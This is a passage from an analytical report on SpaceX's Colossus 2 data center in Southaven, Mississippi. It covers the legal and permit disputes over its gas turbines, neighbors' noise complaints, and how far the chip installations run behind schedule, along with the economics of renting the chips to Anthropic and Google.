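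DeSoto County once failed the 2008 ozone standard. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agenda* (2026) for August includes a second ten-year plan to keep the county within that standard, and only areas that once failed a standard need such a plan. Nitrogen oxides from the plant help form ozone, often some distance downwind.

SpaceXAI agreed in July to monitor emissions, according to Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*. The monitoring may provide better data on what comes out of the exhaust stacks, but finding out what neighbors breathe would also require measuring the air where they live.

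### Noise and health concerns

Residents can hear the turbines even when they can't see or smell anything. One NAACP member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away, wears earplugs to sleep. She worries that breathing the exhaust every day could give her asthma or lung disease. A couple five and a half miles away have cut down on family visits and time in their garden. One of them has been hospitalized with breathing problems in the past, and the couple have talked about moving.

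Taylor Logsdon, whom Gaffney interviewed, bought a house nearby for $79,000 about 11 years ago and doesn't think her family could afford to move. Her children say the noise keeps them awake. Gaffney compares it to a plane that is always taking off, and writes that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it.

Residents sued xAI and SpaceX over the noise in June 2026. They claim it has lowered their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. They want to bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected. This lawsuit could outlast the dispute over air permits, because the permanent plant will also use gas turbines and an air permit wouldn't resolve the noise complaints. But courts often resolve noise claims by awarding money, so the lawsuit is a smaller threat to the chips than the NAACP's case.

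SpaceX says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines, and that it regularly changes how it runs the plant to reduce noise. It has also promised new emission controls for the mobile turbines. The company's investment in Southaven includes Macroharder, a $20 billion project according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The investment brings construction work and could bring the city a lot of property tax, depending on any exemptions. People across the area may share those benefits, but the noise mainly affects those who live closest to the plant.

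### What could the judge order?

The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties. A declaration alone wouldn't switch off any chips, but the other three remedies could reduce SpaceX's power supply, cost it money or both.

**A shutdown** would do the most damage. The NAACP wants the turbines off until xAI has permits for them. If a new permit application took seven months, as the one for the permanent plant did, a shutdown in December would last until July 2027, when the last mobile turbines have to stop anyway.

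Without the mobile turbines, Colossus 2 would depend on whichever permanent turbines are ready and on its new grid connection to TVA. If half of the permanent plant is running and TVA delivers half of the gigawatt Musk expects, the site could power roughly 370,000 to 430,000 chips at full power, fewer than it had in September. SpaceX would have no power for the December batch and would have to slow or switch off chips it already runs.

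To win a preliminary injunction, the NAACP has to show that it will probably win the case and that its members face harm that money can't repair later. The judge then weighs that harm against the harm an injunction would do to xAI and the public. The October ruling helps the NAACP show that it will probably win. The missing air measurements make the harm to its members harder to judge, and the military's use of Grok counts in xAI's favor when the judge weighs the harms.

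SpaceX's argument against an injunction weakens as its power supply improves. Its warning that Grok would stop working was more plausible on 12 October than after TVA connected the site on 29 November. But the state's removal schedule gives the judge a reason not to intervene, so an immediate shutdown of every mobile turbine seems unlikely. She could more easily set earlier removal dates or limit how many turbines run at once.

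**Pollution controls** would probably take less power offline. If SpaceX could fit them while the plant was running, it might shut down five 30 MW turbines at a time, enough to power 50,000 to 60,000 chips. But it may not want to pay for equipment on turbines it has to remove within months, and might remove some early instead.

**Penalties** can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge treats the whole plant as one violation, the maximum for a year is about $45 million. If she counts each of the original 27 turbines separately, it is about $1.2 billion. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 MW from those turbines would support $5 billion to $6 billion in annual revenue, so even the larger penalty would be at most a quarter of that.

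The turbines may also be removed before the lawsuit ends. The final deadline for removing them is only about eight and a half months after the October ruling, and large federal cases often take longer than that to reach a judgment. A shutdown order might then have no effect, but xAI could still owe penalties for the time the turbines ran. The preliminary injunction matters much more than the final judgment for the chips due in December.

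A win for the NAACP would also make SpaceX's fastest way to get power riskier elsewhere. A Mississippi trial court's ruling doesn't bind judges in other states, but opponents of other data centers could use the same federal definition.

### The state's removal schedule

MDEQ's order of 30 July 2026 sets the only binding deadline for the turbines so far. SpaceX agreed to start retiring them on 18 August, and most must stop by April 2027. The day after the order, Engadget reported the company's position under the headline *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (Campbell, 2026). SpaceX told the Memphis Flyer that it would remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027.

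Environmental groups objected that the agreement lets illegal pollution continue for another year, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. Their objection is reasonable, because the state could have held SpaceX to its original condition of 12 months for every turbine. MDEQ declined to tell Rozier why it hadn't. But the order set a legal timetable for removing the turbines, which neither the exemption nor the lawsuit had done.

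The deadlines hold only if MDEQ enforces them. MDEQ has already extended 13 of them and could do so again if the permanent turbines were delayed further. Brown's October ruling makes another extension riskier for SpaceX, since every extra day could add to its federal penalties.

### The permit for the permanent plant

The permanent plant has an air permit, which the mobile fleet lacks. State regulators approved the permit for the plant's 41 turbines on 10 March 2026, despite what Hardiman (2026), in *Mississippi regulators approve xAI turbines in Southaven*, calls "widespread community outcry". The NAACP had objected in its *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* that the draft didn't disclose the 27 turbines already on the site. That omission could matter to a pollution model, since neighbors would breathe exhaust from both fleets while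 they ran together.

Opponents might still challenge the permit board's November decision in state court, and losing that case would hurt SpaceX more than losing the mobile turbines. SpaceX must give up the mobile turbines by July anyway, and it needs the permanent plant to replace them. Without the plant, Colossus 2 would have to rely almost entirely on TVA by next summer.

### Building without water permits

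MDEQ has been stricter with SpaceX about water pollution than about the turbines. Builders in Mississippi need a permit meant to keep rain from washing dirt and chemicals from construction sites into nearby streams. MZX Tech had applied for permits for its Southaven sites, but at a meeting in July 2026 MDEQ learned that work had already begun on about 30 acres. Inspectors confirmed this the next day.

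The violations involve two of the data center sites, Macroharder and the former training facility that is becoming Gun Range. At Gun Range, which is next to Horn Lake Creek, inspectors found unprotected storm drains and too little dust control. They found similar problems with the drains at Macroharder.

MDEQ sent two notices of violation on 10 August and threatened the maximum fine of $25,000 for each day of construction without a permit. SpaceX told investors in a filing on 22 October that the total could reach $6.1 million and that it was negotiating a single settlement. MDEQ wouldn't confirm the amount. That sum equals 244 maximum daily fines, which could cover about eight months of construction at one site or four months at each of two.

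An order to stop work at Gun Range could delay future chips, but the fines probably won't. At Merritt's price, leaving one batch of 220,000 chips idle for a day would cost SpaceX about $8 million, more than the full $6.1 million in fines.

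## Are the new chips running on schedule?

The new chips are only partly on schedule. Minihard, the building for the first 220,000 new chips, was operating by late November 2026, but the site probably didn't have enough power to run all of them at full speed. Gun Range, due by the end of November, had apparently not started. Musk said on 6 December that the site's IT power would roughly double in about 30 days, which would push the end of his plan into the first days of January 2027.

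| Building | New chips | Musk's date | Epoch AI's date | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minihard | 220,000 | Early October 2026 | Late February 2027 (forecast in August) | Operating by 27 November, probably not at full size |
| Gun Range | About 220,000 | End of November 2026 | Early February 2027 | No sign of a start |
| Spam | About 200,000 | December 2026 | Early March 2027 | Warehouse conversion under way |

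The plan has shrunk slightly since September. ServerNews puts Gun Range and Spam at about 420,000 chips together, compared with 440,000 for Musk's last two batches. The full site would then have 1.19 million chips instead of 1.21 million.

### Minihard

SpaceX built Minihard quickly enough for an early October start to be plausible. Epoch AI described no such building in its notes for 6 April and saw a half-finished roof on 15 June. Knuhtsen and colleagues say construction took about five months, so if it began between those two dates, it ended between early September and mid-November.

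In August, Epoch AI did not expect Minihard to be complete until 25 February 2027. Its 27 November entry listed three buildings in operation, so Musk's date was much more accurate than Epoch AI's, even if Minihard opened weeks late.

But a building can be operating while many of its racks are still off. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power from 946 MW in June to 1,246 MW in late November. If all of that 300 MW went to Minihard, it would run about 130,000 to 140,000 chips, or roughly three fifths of the batch. In August, Epoch AI had forecast an increase of 585 MW by the time the building was finished. The building was finished earlier than forecast, but the estimated increase so far is about half the forecast amount.

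SpaceX's figures show similar growth. The company reported 1.4 GW of capacity across both Colossus sites for the second quarter and, according to EconoTimes, 1.7 GW by October. If both figures use SpaceX's nameplate measure, which includes chips that have no power yet, the increase corresponds to about 150,000 GB300s, plus or minus about 50,000 because of rounding. All 220,000 GB300s would have brought the total to 1.85 GW.

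If SpaceX's October figure is a count from 30 September, the last day of the quarter, the rest of the batch could have arrived within the week that Musk promised. But on 3 November, ServerNews still described Minihard's 220,000 chips as planned. Most of the first batch was probably in the building in early October, but there is no good evidence that all of it was running then, or even two months later.

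### Gun Range

Musk gave the second batch a firmer date on 31 October, after walking around the site at midnight and again in the morning. In a post quoted by Harress, he wrote that Gun Range was "tracking to be operational by end of November" and that Spam would follow in December. In September he had said the December batch depended on luck, but this time he did not add that condition.

Gun Range consists of two new single-story buildings on about 56 acres, according to ServerNews, and SpaceX intends to use it for training. Two buildings would suit two clusters of 110,000 chips each, the most that xAI's central switches can connect.

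Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction to take about four months. Whether that fits Musk's deadline depends on when work began. State inspectors found work under way at the Southaven sites in July, and four months from the middle of that month would end in mid-November. But Knuhtsen and colleagues write that on 14 September, when they told clients about new sites at Colossus 2 and in Texas, vertical construction had not begun on any of the data halls. Four months from that date would end in mid-January 2027. Starting on 14 September, SpaceX would have had eleven weeks to put up the walls, install about 3,060 racks and connect them to power and cooling before Musk's deadline.

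xAI probably missed the deadline. Three days before it, Epoch AI left Gun Range off its list of operating buildings and expected it to start running in early February. Eastmoney's report on the new TVA link, which Musk announced on 29 November, also treated two more buildings as still to come.

A few racks could have started running without anyone outside noticing, and Musk might call that operational, but it would still be far short of the 220,000 chips he scheduled for November.

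SpaceX is trying to remove one limit on how fast it can build. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it wants to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers and partly to settle noise complaints.

### Spam

Spam should need less construction because SpaceX is converting a single-story warehouse on about 53 acres. The company has said very little about the project. Before Musk's post, Harress asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state environmental regulator to confirm the plan, and none answered.

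Spam's planned size is odd for Colossus 2, since 200,000 isn't a multiple of 110,000. ServerNews reports that SpaceX wants Spam for inference, which probably explains the size. Chips that answer users' questions don't all have to exchange data through one central switch, so SpaceX has less reason to install them in complete clusters.

A partial opening is also more useful for inference than for training. SpaceX could run inference on the first rows of racks while electricians connect the rest, whereas a large training run would have to wait for most of its cluster. Spam could therefore open in December, as Musk says it will, and still have far fewer than 200,000 working chips at New Year.

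Epoch AI expected Spam in early March, about nine weeks after the end of December. Its date for Gun Range is also nine or ten weeks after Musk's. Delays of that length would be normal for Colossus, where most earlier delays lasted between one and five months.

### More chips than the power can run

Musk and Epoch AI disagree about size even more than about dates. The table below compares the power that Musk's chip counts require with Epoch AI's November estimates. The lower figures for Musk's counts assume 2.15 kilowatts per chip, the average implied by Epoch AI's June estimate. The higher figures use SpaceX's rating for a GB300, plus 14 percent for the network and storage.

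| Stage | Chips, by Musk's plan | IT power they need | IT power, by Epoch AI | Chips that this power could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Minihard | 770,000 | 1.7 GW | 1,246 MW | 550,000 to 580,000 |
| With Gun Range | 990,000 | 2.1 to 2.2 GW | 1,511 MW | 670,000 to 700,000 |
| With Spam | 1,190,000 | 2.6 to 2.7 GW | 1,776 MW | 780,000 to 830,000 |

If Epoch AI is right, Colossus 2 will have enough power in early March 2027 for roughly the number of chips Musk scheduled for early October 2026.

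One cluster of GB300s needs about 251 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects Gun Range and Spam to add 265 MW each, enough for one cluster apiece, but Musk plans roughly two in each. Epoch AI may expect both to open half full, or it may use a standard estimate for a building whose coolers it can't yet see. A standard estimate seems more likely, because the figures are identical even though one site is a converted warehouse and the other is a pair of new buildings. If so, the forecast of 1,776 MW is weak evidence against Musk's total.

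The estimate for November deserves more weight because it describes equipment that already exists. It is also almost exactly the 1,243 MW that five clusters need (one of GB200s and four of GB300s). Those clusters contain the 550,000 chips that Musk said were in place on 24 September, before the first new batch.

Part of this disagreement predates the September plan. Epoch AI based its June figure on the 440,000 chips in SpaceX's share filing, which is one cluster fewer than Musk counted in September. If Epoch AI's count has stayed one cluster below his since then, that accounts for half of the gap in November, and Minihard accounts for the other half.

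### Chips without power, a low estimate or a high count?

The simplest explanation is that SpaceX has installed chips it can't yet run. Epoch AI defines current IT power as what a site can already draw, so a rack waiting for electricity or cooling isn't counted. Musk may well count that rack, as SpaceX does in its nameplate measure.

The electricity supply fits this explanation. In November the mobile turbines at Southaven could produce about 1,430 MW, enough for 1,246 MW of computing equipment in cool weather, with almost nothing in reserve. SpaceX would have needed about half of its unfinished permanent plant to run all 770,000 chips at full power before the TVA link.

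SpaceX could also be running all 770,000 chips with their power capped. At 1,246 MW, each chip would get about three quarters of the power it can use.

Epoch AI's estimate could be too low. Its margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. Musk's 770,000 chips would need 1,660 to 1,740 MW, so his count is possible only at the very top of that range. If Epoch AI overestimates as often as it underestimates, it should underestimate a site by this much in only 10 to 15 percent of cases.

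Epoch AI's figures can also be out of date. On 6 November it was still using its June figure, though Minihard may have been running for a month by then. The newer estimate could be out of date too, but its entry is from 27 November, so it is unlikely to omit much of a batch that was due in early October.

Finally, Musk's count could be too high. The best check on it is SpaceX's figure of 1.7 GW. Subtracting about 320 MW for Colossus 1 leaves enough for roughly 700,000 chips at Colossus 2. That is at least 120,000 more than could run at full speed on the power Epoch AI estimates, and about 70,000 fewer than Musk's schedule called for. If the October figure does use the nameplate measure, it suggests that SpaceX had installed most of the first batch, that Musk's total was somewhat higher than the number installed, and that many of the installed chips were waiting for power.

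Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate is closer to Musk's. They wrote in early November that Colossus 2 was adding about 2 GW in just under a year. Added to the 239 MW of IT power the site had in January 2026, that would bring it to around 2.2 GW near the end of the year, enough for about a million chips. However, their 2 GW may include cooling, and the published part of their analysis doesn't say when the year began.

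### Musk's 30 days

Musk responded to the 1,246 MW figure by promising that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a brief report on a Chinese technology news site. Counting from the report's date, 6 December, the deadline is about 5 January 2027. TMTPost calculates that doubling would bring the site to roughly 2.5 GW, enough for 1.10 to 1.16 million chips.

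This is close to the full plan, only a few days late, and about 700 MW more than Epoch AI expects in March.

Musk's reply makes the most sense if many chips were still waiting for power. If all 770,000 chips were already running and Epoch AI had underestimated the site, adding the 420,000 planned for Gun Range and Spam would increase the total by only 55 percent. If the site started from 1,246 MW instead, those two buildings would add 900 to 960 MW. Doubling would then require another 290 to 340 MW from about 130,000 to 160,000 chips in the three buildings already open. Musk may not have worked it out this carefully, and he may have used "double" loosely. But he seems to have accepted Epoch AI's figure as his starting point, and that figure is too low for the first batch to have been fully running.

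Doubling the power in those 30 days means starting up at least 550,000 chips, or more than 250 racks a day. The fastest expansion in Epoch AI's record of the site, between April and June 2026, averaged about 44 racks a day. So Musk can be right only if most of the racks are already in place and SpaceX mainly has to supply them with electricity and cooling.

The TVA connection could help with that immediately. TVA confirmed on 29 November, the same day as Musk's announcement and two days after Epoch AI's update, that the site was connected to its grid. Even a few hundred megawatts would let SpaceX switch on the rest of Minihard without finishing another building. Reaching 2.5 GW is much harder because it requires the two new buildings, nearly all of the permanent gas plant, and close to the full gigawatt that Musk expects from TVA.

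Colossus 2 is already very large by any of these estimates. On 6 November Epoch AI ranked it second in the world at 946 MW, behind the 1,037 MW site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It ranks first on the revised figure. If Musk gets 2.5 GW in January, Colossus 2 will exceed the planned final size of every other data center Epoch AI tracks, including Microsoft's 2,263 MW Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which isn't due until 2028. If it instead reaches the 1,776 MW that Epoch AI forecasts for March, Fairwater and New Carlisle would both be larger once finished.

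## Who rents the chips, and who pays for the expansion?

Anthropic and Google rent more than half of SpaceX's chips in Memphis and are due to pay about $4 billion a month for them from December 2026. The 660,000 new chips in Musk's September plan should cost SpaceX roughly $54 billion. The company can cover that with rent, loans and money from its June share offering. Its main financial risk is that Anthropic, by far its largest customer, can give notice from January 2027, before the new chips have earned back their cost.

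| Customer | What it rents | Site | Full fee from | Monthly fee | How the contract can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 GPUs | Colossus 1 and 2 | July 2026 | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice by either side after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | Perhaps 545,000 GPUs | Memphis sites | December 2026 | About $3.1 billion | 90 days' notice by either side, from January and March 2027 |
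| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | Colossus 2, apparently | October 2026 | $920 million | 90 days' notice by either side |
| Cursor | Unknown | Colossus 2 | – | – | SpaceX has agreed to buy the company |

### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would also start using GB200s at Colossus 2 in June. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic wanted the chips mainly to run Claude for its subscribers.

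Two weeks later, SpaceX put the fee at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 in its S-1 filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The final prospectus in June gave the number of GPUs as about 325,000, which leaves roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2, or most of one cluster.

The contract was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings.

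The deal has since grown much larger. In October, Anthropic filed for its own share offering and disclosed that it could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by sometime in 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December. Neither side can cancel the several agreements that make up the deal before January or March 2027, depending on the agreement. After that, either side can again cancel with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April and the rest by the end of May.

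At Google's price per chip, the extra $1.85 billion a month in Anthropic's fee would rent about 221,000 more chips, almost exactly two of xAI's clusters, and bring Anthropic's total to about 545,000. This rough estimate is too low if Anthropic pays less per chip than Google, and too high if SpaceX also raised the price of the chips Anthropic already rented.

### Google

Google signed a deal on 5 June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors and memory. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes the filing, which sets the fee at $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. That comes to about $30 billion over 33 months.

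At least some of Google's chips are probably at Colossus 2. The quoted passage doesn't name the site, but xAI told the federal appeals court in October that its Southaven facilities support Gemini, and the number of chips matches one full cluster at Colossus 2.

Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip, more than twice the $3,850 in Anthropic's June contract. Much of the gap comes from the older H100s at Colossus 1. Assuming Google has Blackwell chips, it pays only about 40 percent more than Anthropic per H100-equivalent.

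SpaceX had to provide the chips by 30 September. If it missed that date and a one-month grace period, Google could cancel at once or take fewer chips for a lower fee. SpaceX seems to have delivered the chips. EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026) that SpaceX had 1.7 GW of installed capacity on the day of the deadline. A month later, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026) that Google was paying about $920 million a month.

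### Cursor and possible new customers

Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, uses Colossus 2 as part of a takeover deal. The deal described in the S-1 let SpaceX either buy Anysphere for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for its work, according to Tech Jack Solutions. SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement, so the chips Cursor uses will bring in no outside rent once the merger is complete.

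Three other deals have reached only the stage of talks or expressions of interest:

- **Microsoft.** The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that the two companies discussed a lease over the summer. On 18 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would lease from SpaceX if capacity were available, but gave no price or start date.
- **More for Google.** Musk said on 28 November that Google wants to rent more, without giving details, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says*.
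- **The Pentagon.** Chen (2026), in *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal*, described talks in July over data center capacity worth billions of dollars, and warned that they could still fall through.

Nadella's condition suggests that SpaceX had little large-scale capacity left to offer in November. The contracts with Anthropic and Google cover about 655,000 chips, if the estimate for Anthropic is right. That would be about two thirds of the million chips Memphis would have once Minihard is full, or just under half of the 1.42 million in the complete plan.

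### How much of SpaceX's revenue is rent?

SpaceX reported revenue of $14.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and said that 34.5 percent of it, about $5.0 billion, came from a "Customer B". Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified Customer B as Anthropic, which would make Anthropic a bigger customer of SpaceX's than the US government.

Anthropic's own accounts fit that identification. The company reported receiving $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term contracts in the same quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

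Rental income has made SpaceX's AI unit profitable. The unit lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million. The Decoder reported that Customer B paid about $1.52 billion in the second quarter and the loss fell to $1.26 billion. Customer B's payments then more than tripled, and the unit made its first profit in the third quarter.

Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, wrote in late November that Anthropic and Google already provided more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That estimate is too high for the third quarter. 杨, in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, reports that only one customer besides Anthropic accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, and that this was probably a group of government agencies. If so, Google's share was at most 10 percent, and the combined share was at most 44.5 percent.

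But the claim should be true from December. If SpaceX's other revenue stays at its third-quarter level of about $3.2 billion a month, the $4 billion a month from Anthropic and Google will be 56 percent of the total. SpaceX's annual revenue rate would then be about $86 billion, $14 billion short of the $100 billion that Musk wants by the end of 2026.

### The price of 660,000 chips

Epoch AI estimated in August that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion. That works out to about $81,000 for each of its 440,000 chips, including the buildings and power equipment. At the same rate, the 660,000 new chips would cost $54 billion.

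| Basis | Cost per chip | Cost of 660,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Report of xAI's 2025 purchase, chips alone | $60,000 | $40 billion |
| Merritt's value for a batch of 220,000 | $68,000 | $45 billion |
| Epoch AI, including buildings and power | $81,000 | $54 billion |
| SemiAnalysis's rate of $50 billion per gigawatt | $108,000 | $71 billion |

The lowest figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025), which cites a Wall Street Journal report that xAI would pay at least $18 billion for 300,000 GPUs. That price excludes servers. SemiAnalysis's rate may be too high for this batch because it is for data centers that SpaceX plans to build in 2027 with newer and probably more expensive chips. Epoch AI's figure is the most useful because it covers the same site and nearly the same equipment.

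SpaceX's accounts show spending on about this scale. It spent $12.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (Phillips, 2026). The venture capitalist Tunguz puts second-quarter spending at $15.8 billion. These figures total about $36 billion, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. The match is partly coincidental because SpaceX's total also includes work at Colossus 1 and probably payments for chips that arrived later.

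The 660,000 chips would therefore cost about one and a half times what SpaceX spent on AI in those eighteen months. In August, SpaceX told investors to expect total capital spending of about $18 billion in each of the next two quarters. That now looks too low for the fourth quarter, because Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* puts that quarter's spending at up to $40 billion. If SpaceX kept to its forecast in the third quarter, it could spend $58 billion over the half-year, perhaps $50 billion of it on AI.

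### Where does the money come from?

SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it sold shares in June, more than the whole expansion should cost. It also spends money on rockets and satellites, but they accounted for only $2.5 billion of its capital spending in the second quarter. New shareholders have probably paid for much of the September plan, but the exact split is unknown because SpaceX hasn't published a budget for each batch of chips.

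SpaceX already had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It also leases some of its GB200s, which spreads out their cost but means it has to keep paying even if its own customers leave.

On 25 October Musk said that SpaceX had raised another $40 billion in debt for GPUs. Most of it is callable, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026), which means SpaceX can repay it early. It could refinance at a lower rate if interest rates fall, or pay off the debt if rent comes in quickly.

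Musk said this loan was for GPUs expected in the first half of 2027, so it would help pay for the September plan only if the plan's last batches arrive late. At Epoch AI's cost per chip, $40 billion would pay for about 490,000 more GPUs.

*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) places SpaceX between mature companies like Google and Meta and startups like OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike many AI companies, SpaceX has an investment-grade credit rating and steady income from rockets and Starlink satellite internet. But it earns much less than the largest technology companies and has to borrow more to build on the same scale.

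Nvidia may also help pay for the chips in the expansion planned for 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, forecast that it will offer vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customer or lets it pay later. They think this is why Musk promised to use only Nvidia chips, although SpaceX had considered chips from Google and AMD.

### Ten gigawatts and a third Colossus

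The September plan is a small part of what Musk wants to build. On SpaceX's earnings call in August, he said the company's total capacity should be closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027, up from just over two at the end of 2026. The added capacity would use Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The Decoder estimates that SpaceX could need more than two million Rubin GPUs.

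Musk originally planned to add at least 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly more than 10. At $50 billion per gigawatt, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of that plan at $300 billion to $500 billion. SpaceX has since raised its estimate for 2027 to about 13 GW, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $58 billion a year, and its new $40 billion loan would pay for less than a gigawatt.

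The largest proposed site is in Cochise County, Arizona. Musk named it Colossus 3 on 27 November, though some writers already use that name for Macroharder. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the site covers about 747 acres and could draw up to 6 GW, almost twice as much as Colossus 2 would need with all of Musk's planned chips.

SpaceX doesn't have permission to build it yet. The county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December, but Arizona's attorney general has asked it to wait. The electricity contracts also need approval from a state commission. SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and says the project would create 1,000 jobs. The Arizona public radio station KJZZ reports that the site would run on gas turbines until the local utility could supply enough power, as Colossus 2 did.

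News reports put the cost of the Arizona project at $50 billion. That can't include enough chips to use 6 GW, because the total would then be about $300 billion at SemiAnalysis's rate. The $50 billion may cover only the buildings and power supply, or a first phase. The $74 billion that the Milwaukee Sun reports for new sites in Texas and Arizona together could be incomplete in the same way.

### Why the investment could pay off

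At Google's price, the rent on new chips covers their cost in just under ten months. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of 110,000 costs about $9 billion, and Google pays $920 million a month for that many. Power and cooling would add only about $23 million a month, or 2.5 percent of the rent, even at $100 per megawatt-hour.

Google's rent works out to roughly $45 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Cleanview's estimate for AI data centers in general is $10 million to $12 million. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to speed, since SpaceX can provide a very large cluster in three to five months and almost no one else can.

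AI companies may be able to afford that price. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to its models on GB300s, more than twice Google's rent. But that figure comes from a simulation and doesn't include the cost of training. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, about 1.7 times the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure.

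SemiAnalysis forecasts that SpaceX's revenue could be running at $300 billion a year by the end of 2027. It assumes that SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds that year and uses the rest for its own models and Cursor's. Renting out 5 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt would bring in $250 billion, and the Anthropic and Google contracts would add about $48 billion. The forecast is very sensitive to price. The same 5 GW would bring in $150 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt, the low end of SemiAnalysis's range, and $50 billion to $60 billion at Cleanview's rates.

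SpaceX also told US securities regulators in June that if a customer left, it could use the chips for its own models or easily find other companies to take the capacity, because advanced AI computing was scarce. Microsoft's and Google's interest in November supports the claim that other companies would take it. The short contracts have also helped SpaceX so far by letting it sign new terms with Anthropic within months instead of waiting until 2029.

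### Why the rent may not last

The same short contracts will favor customers if prices fall. A cluster takes almost ten months to pay for itself even at Google's rate, but the notice period is only three months. If Anthropic gives notice on its agreements as soon as it can, it will owe SpaceX between $12 billion and $19 billion for the months from December on, out of a possible $120.5 billion.

Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts, and that it plans to replace the short-term computing with long-term capacity. It doesn't name SpaceX in that passage, but Cape Fear Advisors conclude that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX has the highest average monthly cost of any supplier Anthropic names and is the only one Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

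The full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter nearly equals everything Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If its other computing costs stay the same, Anthropic would need about $24 billion in quarterly revenue, an increase of 43 percent, to keep computing costs at the same share of revenue. Anthropic grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, so it may get there quickly, but it would have a strong reason to cut back if growth slowed.

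Anthropic may still not be ready to leave in the spring. Its planned suppliers include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, and it has committed more than $100 billion to each of the last three, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But much of its future capacity depends on suppliers that still need financing, buildings or permits. About $214 billion of its commitments depend on such conditions or can be cancelled, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. If it needs more capacity before then, it will probably keep renting most of SpaceX's chips, perhaps at a lower price.

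Anthropic and Google also compete with SpaceX's own Grok models. SpaceX can't use the chips they rent to improve Grok, and it gives up rent on any chips it uses for Grok itself. At Google's price, a three-month training run on 110,000 chips would cost SpaceX about $2.8 billion in lost rent. Musk has told engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offense, according to Udinmwen.

Newer chips could lower the rent too. SpaceX plans to buy Rubin chips in enormous numbers in 2027, and other companies will also install them, so customers will have less reason to pay today's prices for a GB300. Older chips can still bring in rent, as Anthropic is still renting H100s that xAI installed in 2024. But SpaceX has to earn most of its money back while computing capacity is scarce, and its own expansion will help end the shortage.

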